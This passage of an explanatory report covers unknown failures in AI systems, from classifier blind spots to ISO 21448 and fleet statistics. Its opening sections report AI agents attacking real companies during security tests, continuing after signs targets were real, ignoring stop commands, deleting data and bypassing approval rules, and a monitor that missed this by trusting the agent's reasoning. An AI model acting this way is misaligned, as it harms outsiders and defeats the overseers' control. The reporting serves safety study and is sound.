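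These replays begin with a record of what the model had already done, so they may partly measure its tendency to continue a course of action. They are weaker evidence of whether it would start an attack. The researchers also used language models to classify most of the results and could not check every classification by hand.

Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real in its reasoning, assuming the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented the incident. The research model chose to stop, but it continued in most replays, and Anthropic thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

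A separate case involved no misconfiguration. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. Anthropic has not yet assessed this case in the same way, but it casts doubt on the idea that correct configuration would have solved the problem.

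The open connection explains how the agents came to harm outsiders, but not why some of them continued after signs that their targets were real. A correct configuration would have protected the organisations but left this behaviour undiscovered, at least for a while. Anthropic had reported milder examples in the documents it publishes with its models, but it had not anticipated behaviour this severe because it had never tested a model on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

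Irregular, by contrast, argues that the incident is not notable evidence about any particular model, because the website was poorly protected and most advanced models could have broken into it. That is a reasonable point about the models' abilities, but if models from several companies attacked the same real site, they may all share the tendency that Anthropic found in its own models.

In all of the experiments, Anthropic studied its own models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the hacking incidents, with access to records and staff. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its research was separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

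### What changed afterwards

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It then required every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules:

- Test environments have no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Testers ask the model to try to escape before the real tests begin, under close supervision.
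- Testers confirm that the task has a solution, because agents that cannot solve a task often look outside its limits.
- The prompt lists what the agent may and may not attack, and phrases limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" replaces "You do not have internet access".
- A monitor watches each run and stops it if the agent goes out of bounds.

This small change of wording is useful because an instruction not to use the internet still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas a statement that there is no connection would then be false, just when a safeguard is needed.

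However, a monitor can make the same mistake as the agent it watches. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor, itself an AI system, accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. A simple rule that stops a run whenever a machine connects to an outside address would be even more independent of the agent, since nothing the agent writes could affect it, but it would be useless in tests that need internet access.

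Anthropic also added simulated versions of the incidents to its tests. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true, so the results may not predict what they would do to a real company.

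Irregular disabled the scenario, reviewed its logs and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also recommends checking invented company names before every run, because someone may register a matching website after the first check. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised concerns about Meta's containment, its detection of unusual activity and how it authorises reduced safeguards in tests.

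### A study of 695 incidents

Agents also cause harm in ordinary use, where their users may be as poorly informed as the companies were in these tests. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 such incidents from two public databases of reported harms and controversies involving AI. They searched 3,754 records for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They then removed duplicates and read the source reports, keeping only cases that involved a real agent, an actual failure and an interaction with people.

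Their broad definition of an agent includes chatbots. They classified 453 incidents as low autonomy, where a person was involved at each step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent worked alone between a person's instructions or checks. They then sorted the failures into 12 "failure modes", and many incidents had more than one.

| Failure mode | What went wrong | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy |
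|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People did not know they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | Users could not tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | Users could not see what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | Users could not easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent did more than the user had asked | 261 | 91 |
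| Failure goes undetected | Nobody noticed a mistake before it had effects | 152 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People saw the problem too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or take over did not work | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Those affected could not undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Behaviour moved away from its purpose over time | 56 | 13 |
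| Overextension of delegated authority | The agent used old permissions for new purposes | 44 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | Users came to rely on the agent too much | 54 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues argue that what users can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on the agent's setup, as well as on the model. One user asked an agent to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. A director at Meta saw an agent deleting her email, but it continued despite the stop commands she sent from her phone. By the time she reached her computer, it had deleted more than 200 messages. Another agent deleted a company's database and all its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to react. An agent that erased an entire disk drive used a command that bypassed the recycle bin, so the user could not restore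 the files.

Agents sometimes harm people or organisations that have no dealings with them, such as the companies that Claude attacked. While exploring a booking system for its user, one agent removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not put them back.

The usual remedy, making the agent ask for approval before it does anything important, can also fail. Amazon required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but a coding agent that had inherited an engineer's access rights bypassed the rule and took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues also observe that an agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt against its other instructions, which fits how quickly the reminder to Mythos 5 lost its effect. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) therefore recommends enforcing permissions outside the model, with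 a separate system deciding whether to allow each action the agent proposes.

The counts do not measure how common each failure is. The databases rely on public reports, which over-represent severe harm, consumer products and events covered in English-language news. The databases also rarely record how much the agent did between human checks or whether anyone could have undone the result. High-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so differences between the two groups may partly reflect newer products.

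The search by Wang and colleagues also missed many incidents. They checked 280 of the records it had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. That rate implies roughly 230 missed incidents, about a quarter of the relevant ones in the databases. All 23 incidents found in the check fit the existing failure modes, so the list of failure modes is probably more complete than the incident counts.

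The databases have larger gaps. One has 20 entries with "agent" in the title and the other has 16, but only six incidents appear in both. If the two collected reports independently, that overlap would imply about 53 such incidents in total, of which they hold 30 between them. The true number is probably higher, because both are likely to pick up the most widely reported cases.

No such estimate can include failures that nobody has noticed. When Wang and colleagues copied the databases on 17 June 2026, Claude and Gemini had already broken into real organisations, but Anthropic did not start looking for such break-ins until five weeks later.

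## Experiments in finding a classifier's confident errors

Anthropic found three of its agents' four break-ins within two days of starting to look. Since 2011, researchers have tested ways to find a simpler kind of failure, confident errors by classifiers. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "cat" and "dog". The warehouse detector made a confident error when it output "path clear" with 98 per cent confidence.

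### Why the model's own confidence does not help

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates these animals, so the model may learn to use colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It will then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. The model calculates its confidence from the same features as its label, so if the dog's nose doesn't affect the label, it can't lower the confidence either.

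A well-calibrated model can still be confidently wrong about every input of a particular kind. Suppose a model labels 1,000 pictures "cat", each with 90 per cent confidence, and 100 of the labels are wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated, but all 100 wrongly labelled pictures may show white dogs. The confidence figures would be the same if the errors were scattered at random.

People can rarely check every output, so they often label the cases the model is least certain about. This is a sensible way to improve a model, because errors are common among those cases. But it misses confident errors. A white dog labelled "cat" with 95 per cent confidence is so far down the list that nobody checks it.

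Random checks cover every kind of case but take too long when the important ones are rare. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost describe a company that wants to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech, which make up fewer than one page in 1,000. If its classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of both hateful and harmless pages, people would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it had missed. The company cannot rely on complaints either, because often nobody reports a missed page, whereas a cardholder will report a fraudulent payment that a bank's software missed.

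### Paying people to beat the machine

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to find pages that the classifier would get wrong and submit their addresses. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, then judged what each page contained.

The first versions worked badly. Workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's answer immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful, because these were easier to find than hateful pages it missed. Some submitted random web addresses and disputed every answer.

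The final version split the two kinds of wrong output into separate tasks and tied payment to the classifier's confidence. Workers received 1 cent for every five addresses, plus up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. A wrong answer given with nearly 100 per cent confidence earned the full bonus, and one given with 75 per cent confidence earned proportionally less. Workers also received a small bonus for pages that the classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence.

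Attenberg and colleagues compared this with a common quality check, in which student reviewers examined equal numbers of pages from each confidence band. That check finds more wrong outputs than a purely random one because it includes more low-confidence cases.

| Classifier | Wrong outputs among pages in the quality check | Wrong outputs among pages that workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9 per cent | 27 per cent |
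| Adult content | 16 per cent | more than 25 per cent |

These percentages overstate the workers' success, because the workers saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page. The percentages exclude pages the workers discarded, so they don't show that workers found more wrong outputs per hour than the students did.

The difference in severity is more informative. In a quarter of the wrong outputs that workers found, the classifier had called an objectionable page harmless with 100 per cent confidence. The classifier had been unsure about most of the wrong outputs found in the quality check.

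The pages the workers found also followed patterns. A new model trained on some of them classified the rest fairly accurately, which it could not have done if each page had been a one-off. The two methods found different weaknesses, since a model trained on the workers' pages did poorly on the errors from the quality check, and vice versa.

The workers had no special training, but they knew things the classifier's builders didn't. A builder might never think of hatred towards dwarfs, a real example from the paper, but someone who has come across a page expressing it can submit that page. Many of these confident errors were probably unknown unknowns only to the builders.

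### A bandit that chooses what to check

Beat the Machine leaves all the searching to people. Lakkaraju, Kamar, Caruana and Horvitz gave most of it to an algorithm and asked people only to label the cases it selected. Their method needs no access to the model's workings or training data:

1. Choose a critical class, a label that is costly when wrong, and collect all the cases to which the model gave that label with more than 65 per cent confidence.
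2. Divide these cases into groups that have short descriptions, such as reviews that contain one word but not another. The algorithm favours groups whose members have similar features and similar confidence, and that differ from the other groups.
3. Have a person check one case from each group.
4. Give each group a score, and have the person check a random case from the group with the highest score. Repeat this step until the budget for checks runs out.

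The last step is a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after slot machines. A gambler has to divide her coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better.

The reward for each check is 1 if it reveals a confident error and 0 if it does not, minus a penalty between 0 and 0.2. The penalty increases with length for texts and is always 0.2 for pictures, so the reward for checking a picture is 0.8 if the label was wrong and −0.2 if it was right. A group's score is its average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, √(2 ln *n* ÷ *m*), where *n* is the number of checks so far and *m* is the number of those checks in that group. The bonus is large for groups that people have hardly checked.

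Suppose a model has labelled several hundred pictures "cat", and the algorithm has divided them into small white faces (mostly white chihuahuas), white cats and brown animals (mostly brown dogs). The person checks one picture from each group. The small white face is a dog, and the other two animals are cats. The first group's score is 0.8 + √(2 ln 3 ÷ 1), or 2.28. In this invented round, the next two checks go as follows:

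| Checks so far | Latest result | Score of small white faces | Score of each other group | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One confident error, among the small white faces | 2.28 | 1.28 | Small white faces |
| 4 | Another confident error | 1.98 | 1.47 | Small white faces |
| 5 | A real cat | 1.50 | 1.59 | One of the other groups |

After five checks, the small white faces still have the highest average reward, 0.47. A rule based only on averages would keep choosing them and might never find the brown dogs. The bonus makes the algorithm try another group.

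Each check removes a case from its group, so the algorithm also gives old results less weight as the group shrinks. It multiplies each old result by the number of cases left in the group now, divided by the number left when the person made that check. If 40 pictures were left then and 20 are left now, the result counts half as much. This has little effect in the example because the groups are still almost full.

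Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets:

- 10,000 sentences from film reviews, which the model sorted into positive and negative. The researchers had removed some kinds of negative sentence from the training data.
- 10,000 sentences about films, sorted into objective and subjective, with a similar gap.
- 50,000 Amazon reviews. The model learned from reviews of electronics and then had to classify reviews of books.
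- 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. The training data contained only black dogs and only cats of other colours.

People could check a fifth of the confident cases in each dataset. The grouping concentrated the confident errors in relatively few groups. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the errors were spread, was 32 to 37 per cent lower than in random groups of the same sizes. The bandit rule then collected more reward than about eight rival rules on three of the datasets, and slightly less than one rival on the Amazon reviews. On the pictures, the algorithm often selected white chihuahuas and brown dogs and rarely selected white cats.

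Three of these tests were easier than real use because the researchers created the gaps by removing particular kinds of example from the training data, which makes confident errors cluster. Only the Amazon reviews had a gap that nobody had designed.

### Whether the search beats chance

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object to counting every wrong output above 65 per cent confidence as a discovery. Even a well-calibrated model produces some wrong outputs above that level, so finding them reveals nothing new about it. They propose dividing the number of wrong outputs a search finds by the number that the model's confidence predicts. If people check 50 cases with an average confidence of 80 per cent, they should expect ten wrong outputs. Finding ten gives a ratio of 1, and finding 20 gives 2, a sign that the search has found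 a real weakness.

By this measure, the bandit did no better on cat and dog pictures than checking the least certain cases. It also did poorly in a later test. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) calibrated their classifiers, then ran each search 1,000 times on each of three sets of pictures, with 50 checks per run. The bandit's ratio was about 1 for cats and dogs and for footwear. It was nearly 2 for faces, but so was the ratio for random checking, because that model, trained on colour photographs and tested on grey ones, was overconfident in general.

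Bennette and colleagues did better with a search that measures how much a picture's pixels must change before the model changes its label. If a picture needs only a small change compared with others the model labels with similar confidence, its label probably depends on something fragile. On the cat and dog pictures, this search found wrong outputs at four times the predicted rate after 20 checks and at more than twice the predicted rate after 50. Many of the pictures showed dogs with pale fur or against pale backgrounds, which pointed to the gap in the training data.

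Both retests favour their authors' own methods, but both used another team's published code for the bandit. They are good evidence that a search can look productive when it finds only wrong outputs that anyone would expect.

### When confident errors do not cluster, or people cannot recognise them

Beat the Machine and the bandit both assume that confident errors cluster, so that finding one helps to find others. Lakkaraju and colleagues add that the recorded features must distinguish the cluster from other cases. Otherwise, they write, no algorithm can do better than blind search.

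The warehouse robots could easily break this assumption. Suppose one robot in twenty has a smear on its lens that makes its detector miss people, but the image files do not record which robot took them. If the smear is too faint to affect the recorded features, the grouping algorithm will spread the smeared images evenly over its groups. Every group will then contain the same share of confident errors, so the bandit's checks will not help it choose which group to search next.

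The cat and dog retest may be a milder case. Maurer and Bennette derived the search features from raw pixel values, and two images of white dogs in different poses may have quite different pixel values.

The other assumption is that a person can recognise a wrong output and see what is wrong with it. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) tested a demanding version of this. The researchers showed people confident errors made by two text classifiers. Many of the errors had been provoked by swapping words or letters. The participants suggested causes and wrote new examples, and the researchers retrained the classifiers on those examples. Separately, GPT-3.5, an older language model from OpenAI, also suggested causes and wrote examples for retraining.

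People's examples worked well when the task was to decide whether two sentences meant the same, and in one test they cut confident errors by 56 per cent. One participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible verse, which GPT-3.5 missed. In another task, judging whether one text follows from another, several participants did not fully understand what they had to do. In one test their examples raised the number of confident errors by 5.46 per cent, from 1,923 to 2,028. The checks for careless answers did not remove their work because these participants were trying.

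Across all the tests, examples from GPT-3.5 reduced confident errors by an average of 22.37 per cent, compared with 15.78 per cent for examples from people. The 168 participants cost $1,072, and GPT-3.5 cost $46.

### Searches that use language models

An older paper, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, gave people a rule that approximated how a model makes its confident predictions and asked them to find cases that contradicted it. Most work since then has focused on finding "error slices", groups of wrong outputs that share a describable feature. According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), early methods clustered wrong outputs and then described each cluster, while later ones label every case with attributes before grouping the cases.

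Language models now write many of the descriptions of error groups. *GH-ESD* (2025) looks for failures of object detectors. A language model proposes patterns of failure, and a second model that handles both images and text checks them against particular regions of the images. This could help with the warehouse detector, because a language model might propose "people crouching" even though no engineer had thought of it. *CB-SLICE* (2026) instead describes each group by the concepts the classifier relies on, such as dark skin in images of melanoma, so the description also suggests a cause.

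People are still useful for confirming that wrong outputs belong together, but they may need to label fewer of them. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that identifies toxic comments and can do badly on comments about a particular group of people. Its algorithms selected the cases whose group membership was least certain for labelling, and identified several such groups with competitive accuracy using 2 to 10 per cent of the available membership labels. Uncertainty works here because the outputs are already known to be wrong, and the only question is which group they belong to.

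*ProbeLLM* (2026) automates the search for failures of language models. Across the models tested, the number of distinct clusters of failures had a correlation of 0.864 with the average rate of wrong answers. The paper interprets this as evidence that weaker models fail in more ways. However, a clustering algorithm may also produce more clusters simply because it has more wrong answers to sort.

Proposing patterns automatically also creates a statistical problem. If a language model suggests 200 patterns that have no real connection to a classifier's wrong outputs, and engineers test each at the usual 5 per cent level, about ten will look genuine by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore argues for proposing and validating patterns in separate steps, and calibrates its audits with decoys.

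A search through a fixed dataset also cannot find errors on cases the dataset lacks. If none of the warehouse company's test photographs shows a crouching person, neither a bandit nor a language model will find the detector failing on one. *FailureAtlas* avoids this limit because it studies models that create images from text, and it can write a new request for any combination to be tested. Testing a detector this way requires new photographs or a realistic simulator.

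### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

All these searches are meant to be run before a failure does harm. A novelty detector, also called an out-of-distribution detector, instead monitors the inputs while the system is running. When it raises an alarm, the system can slow down, switch to a simpler controller or call an operator.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how out-of-distribution detectors work. Some measure the distance between a new input and the nearest training examples, and some estimate how densely the training data cover the region around the input. Others compress the input, reconstruct it and measure how much the reconstruction differs from the original. Still others use the classifier's own confidence, so they can miss its confident errors.

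None of these quantities is a measure of danger. The review's examples show that unfamiliar inputs can be harmless and familiar ones dangerous:

| | The system behaves safely | The system may behave unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A robot avoids obstacles under the white ceilings it was trained on | A car meets a traffic sign that was in its training data but that the model failed to learn |
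| Unfamiliar input | The same robot works under a black ceiling | A robot meets a new type of obstacle |

A detector that responds to every difference will stop the robot under the black ceiling, although the colour of a ceiling has nothing to do with avoiding obstacles. The same detector may raise no alarm for the unlearned sign. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe" and judge a system's safety by how accurately its detector separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. They want detectors to respond only to features that matter for the task, but somebody has to know which features those are.

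The experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues supports the distinction. In their test of the complete method, two of the rival searches picked the pictures least like the training data. Both did worse than the bandit, even though they had access to the training data and the bandit did not. A picture of a white dog is not especially unusual compared with training data that includes thousands of white cats. The review also describes a comparison of 20 detectors trained with unreliable labels, in which many could not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones that the classifier had got wrong.

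Detectors built on large pretrained models look more accurate. Researchers gave one detector the names of the unfamiliar categories, which nobody can do for an unknown unknown, and it identified more than 90 per cent of the unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones.

False alarms limit how sensitive any detector can be. If a robot's camera takes ten images a second and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000, the robot will get a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. The review warns that too many false alarms would slow the system and make operators distrust it. It still treats missing an unfamiliar input as the greater danger in safety-critical use, and recommends setting numerical targets for both kinds of error before development begins.

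Hodge and colleagues conclude that such detectors will be a "vital component" of safe autonomous systems, as one safeguard among several. They also find little work on verifying the detectors for safety-critical use. Most studies examine how unfamiliar data affects the model, but not how that changes the behaviour of the whole system. Speed also matters, because a robot that has to start braking within half a second can't use an alarm that arrives after a second. Very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and fewer still give the longest time it could take.

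## ISO 21448 and the estimation of hazards not yet seen

Engineers who have found 30 kinds of failure still do not know how many remain. Car makers need at least a rough estimate, because they must decide whether a car is safe enough to sell before they know everything that can go wrong. ISO 21448, the 2022 standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, sets out a procedure for this decision. Its critics doubt that anyone can complete the hardest step, showing that the remaining unknown hazards are rare enough.

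### The four areas

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers dangers that remain when a car works as designed. ISO 21448 sorts driving situations, or scenarios, into four numbered areas. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists them. The examples below come from the invented warehouse.

| Area | Do the engineers know the scenario? | Is it hazardous? | Example |
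|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | A worker stands in a well-lit aisle |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | A worker stands in an aisle too dim for the camera |
| 3 | No | Yes | A worker crouches at the bottom shelf |
| 4 | No | No | A worker carries a ladder, and the detector happens to cope |

Engineers shrink area 2 by improving the design or restricting where the system may operate. They shrink area 3 by discovering its scenarios, which then belong to area 2. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) describes the standard's "ultimate goal" as an argument that the remaining risk is sufficiently low, so engineers do not have to empty area 3.

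Written assumptions are a good place to start looking for area 3 scenarios. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* examines software that plans a car's path on German motorways. The specification assumes that all vehicles drive forwards, that there are no pedestrians or cyclists, and that the digital map is always accurate. A reviewer can ask what the car would do if a driver came the wrong way or the map were wrong, as Cruise's was.

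### From a missed vehicle to a collision

Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a car that should brake for a stopped vehicle to explain the causal model behind the standard:

1. The car has a functional insufficiency, an object detector that misses too many obstacles.
2. A triggering condition activates it. The stopped vehicle looks unusual, for example, and the weather is bad.
3. The detector produces a wrong output, and keeps producing it as the car approaches.
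4. The car does not brake. The standard calls this hazardous behaviour.
5. Because a vehicle is blocking the lane, the lack of braking can now lead to a collision. This combination is a hazardous event.
6. The car hits the vehicle, unless one of the drivers reacts in time.

Engineers can work through this sequence from either end. They can begin with the intended behaviour, braking for a stationary vehicle, and apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "more". The results include no braking, too little braking, and braking so hard that someone hits the car from behind. They can list a dangerous behaviour this way, and plan a safeguard against it, even while its causes are unknown unknowns.

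Engineers working from the other end look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Different features of a scenario matter in each direction. The colour of the stopped vehicle may affect whether the camera detects it, but not how badly people are hurt in a collision. A slippery road makes a collision more likely without changing the camera's image. Engineers who test only the detector would therefore have no reason to vary the road surface, and might never find that a slightly late detection is harmless on a dry road but dangerous on ice.

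The procedure also allows analysts to accept a risk without looking for its causes if they put the hazard in the lowest severity class or judge that people can easily control it. A mistake in either judgment leaves all of the hazard's causes unexamined.

### What accident-free miles can prove

Road testing covers every cause of death, including causes that nobody has thought of. Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without killing anyone, and let *p* be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. If *p* is 3/*n*, the chance of no deaths is about 5 per cent. It is lower still if *p* is higher, so statisticians treat 3/*n* as the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on *p*.

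According to RAND, an American research organisation, 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, when Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles. That is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For the upper limit to be as low as this human rate, *n* has to be 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles without a death. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in mid-2025, covering that distance would take more than two and a half years. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the company changes the software, because the new version may have different faults.

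Many safe fleets would also fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers has a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74 per cent chance. One death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, but it does not prove that the fleet is dangerous.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes longer still. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to establish a 20 per cent improvement. It criticises RAND and two companies for basing such estimates on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. It proposes limits for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The limit of 3/*n* does not depend on the bell curve.

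A fleet can be compared with human drivers much sooner on injuries than on deaths. RAND gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, so about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough. But a fleet that avoided minor collisions could have few injuries and still have many deaths if it had a rare fault that was usually fatal.

Neither figure indicates what the unknown causes are or how many there are. The number of causes matters a great deal to a company that plans to repair its cars as it learns from them.

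### The chance that the next event is new

While working on the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If engineers sort a fleet's 50 dangerous events into kinds, and eight of the events are the only ones of their kind, the estimate is 8/50, or 16 per cent.

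This works because an event picked at random from the 50 can be treated as one that has not happened yet. It would be of a new kind only if none of the other 49 events were of that kind, which is true of eight of the 50.

If kind *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all dangerous events, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in *n* events is the sum of *n pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds. Dividing by *n* gives the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that an event belongs to a kind that did not occur in the *n* − 1 events before it. Engineers can therefore estimate this chance by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by *n*, without knowing how many kinds exist or how common any of them is.

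The estimate is the combined probability of all unseen kinds of event. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that it does not give the probability of each kind. The 16 per cent could come from one unseen kind, which would probably turn up soon, or from a thousand kinds that would take decades to appear. The estimate also does not measure how severe the new events will be.

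The Good-Turing estimate is crude when the sample is small. With five events, it can only be 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100 per cent. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) works out how large its error can be for a given number of events and kinds of event. Because fatal crashes are rare, a company would have to apply the estimate to near misses and assume that they have similar causes to fatal crashes.

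Statisticians and ecologists have used such estimates for decades, but *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) finds that few people have explicitly connected them to the risks of deploying machine learning. The paper extends them to situations that appear in the data too rarely for a model to handle reliably. For example, a detector trained on only two examples of crouching workers is not much better prepared to detect them than one trained on none.

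### Two fleets with the same record

Two hypothetical fleets each have one dangerous event per million miles. In the first, the events come from 10 equally common kinds, and in the second from 10,000. Each fleet drives 100 million miles, and its engineers then fix the cause of every kind of event they have seen.

| | 10 kinds | 10,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events in 100 million miles | 100 | 100 |
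| Average number of times each kind occurs | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds seen at least once | 10 | about 99 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost none | about 99 |
| Good-Turing estimate | about 0 per cent | about 99 per cent |
| Events in the next 100 million miles, after repairs | almost none | about 99 |

A kind that occurs 0.01 times on average has a chance of 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1 per cent, of occurring at least once. The second fleet's engineers therefore find only about 1 per cent of the kinds, and their repairs remove about 1 per cent of the risk. If they kept repairing each new kind as it appeared, they would need about 7 billion miles, or 66 years at two million miles a week, to halve the risk.

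The two fleets have the same accident rate before the repairs, so a regulator could not tell them apart from that rate alone, but their Good-Turing estimates are clearly different.

The example is a smaller version of one by Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, which compares 100 kinds of "surprise" with 100,000. With 100,000 kinds, a billion miles of testing and repair raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million. Koopman calls such a collection of individually rare dangers a heavy tail.

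Real fleets probably have both common and rare kinds of dangerous event. Suppose half of a fleet's dangerous events come from ten common kinds and half from 10,000 rare ones. In the first 100 million miles, the engineers find nearly all of the common kinds, and their repairs halve the risk. In the next 100 million miles, the same effort reduces the remaining risk by only about half a per cent, so extrapolating from the first result would greatly overestimate later progress. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that, for this reason, a process of driving, failing and fixing might never make a car acceptably safe.

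*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the argument to ISO 21448. With a heavy-tailed distribution of hazards, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3) could cost more than any company can afford, even if all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is ready.

The arithmetic is sound, but only data from real roads can show whether they resemble the second fleet. In his 2018 slides, Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". He is more definite in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), where he writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found that there are too many rare situations to catch them all. He does not say how many dangerous events were the only ones of their kind. A robotaxi company could count them from its own records.

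### What the estimate assumes

The estimate assumes that the next event will occur on the same roads, in the same weather and with the same software. A company that expands from city streets to freeways needs a new estimate for freeways. Even a fleet that stays in one city will meet new vehicles, road layouts and local habits.

The estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind assumes that events are independent, but robotaxis that run the same software can fail in groups. Suppose ten kinds of event have each happened once, and one badly marked road closure has misled ten cars. If an engineer counts each misled car as an event, there are 20 events, half of them the only ones of their kind, and the estimate is 50 per cent. If the engineer counts the closure as one event, there are 11 events, all of different kinds, and the estimate is 100 per cent.

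A related mistake is to assume that conditions are independent when calculating how often a known hazard will arise. Suppose a car meets a stopped vehicle once every 1,000 miles and drives through dense fog for one mile in every 100. If these were independent, it would meet a stopped vehicle in fog once every 100,000 miles. But fog causes crashes and queues. If stopped vehicles are ten times as common in fog as they are on average, the car will meet one there every 10,000 miles. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* notes that ISO 21448 requires engineers to account for this kind of dependence.

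The estimate of hazards not yet seen depends on how engineers sort the events they have seen. They might treat every drive into a closed lane as one kind, or separate missed ramp signs from missed cones. Narrower kinds give a higher estimate. The most useful rule is probably to group two events if one repair would prevent both, but engineers can apply it only once they know the causes. Waymo's school-bus passes, for example, looked alike but seem to have had several causes. The count also omits events that nobody noticed, such as a break-in recorded only in an unread test log.

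**Repairs can fail or introduce new faults.** Koopman warns that new training data may not correct a learned behaviour, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the problem comes from training a single model to do the whole driving task. In the fleet with 10,000 kinds of event, each kind occurs once in 10 billion miles, so 100 successful repairs together prevent one event per 100 million miles. One bad repair that causes an event every 100 million miles would cancel that benefit.

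These problems make the estimate too uncertain to certify a car as safe, so it is more useful as a warning. If most of a fleet's dangerous events are still the first of their kind after 100 million miles, engineers should not expect to make the fleet safe by fixing the cause of each event.

### Safeguards that do not need a list

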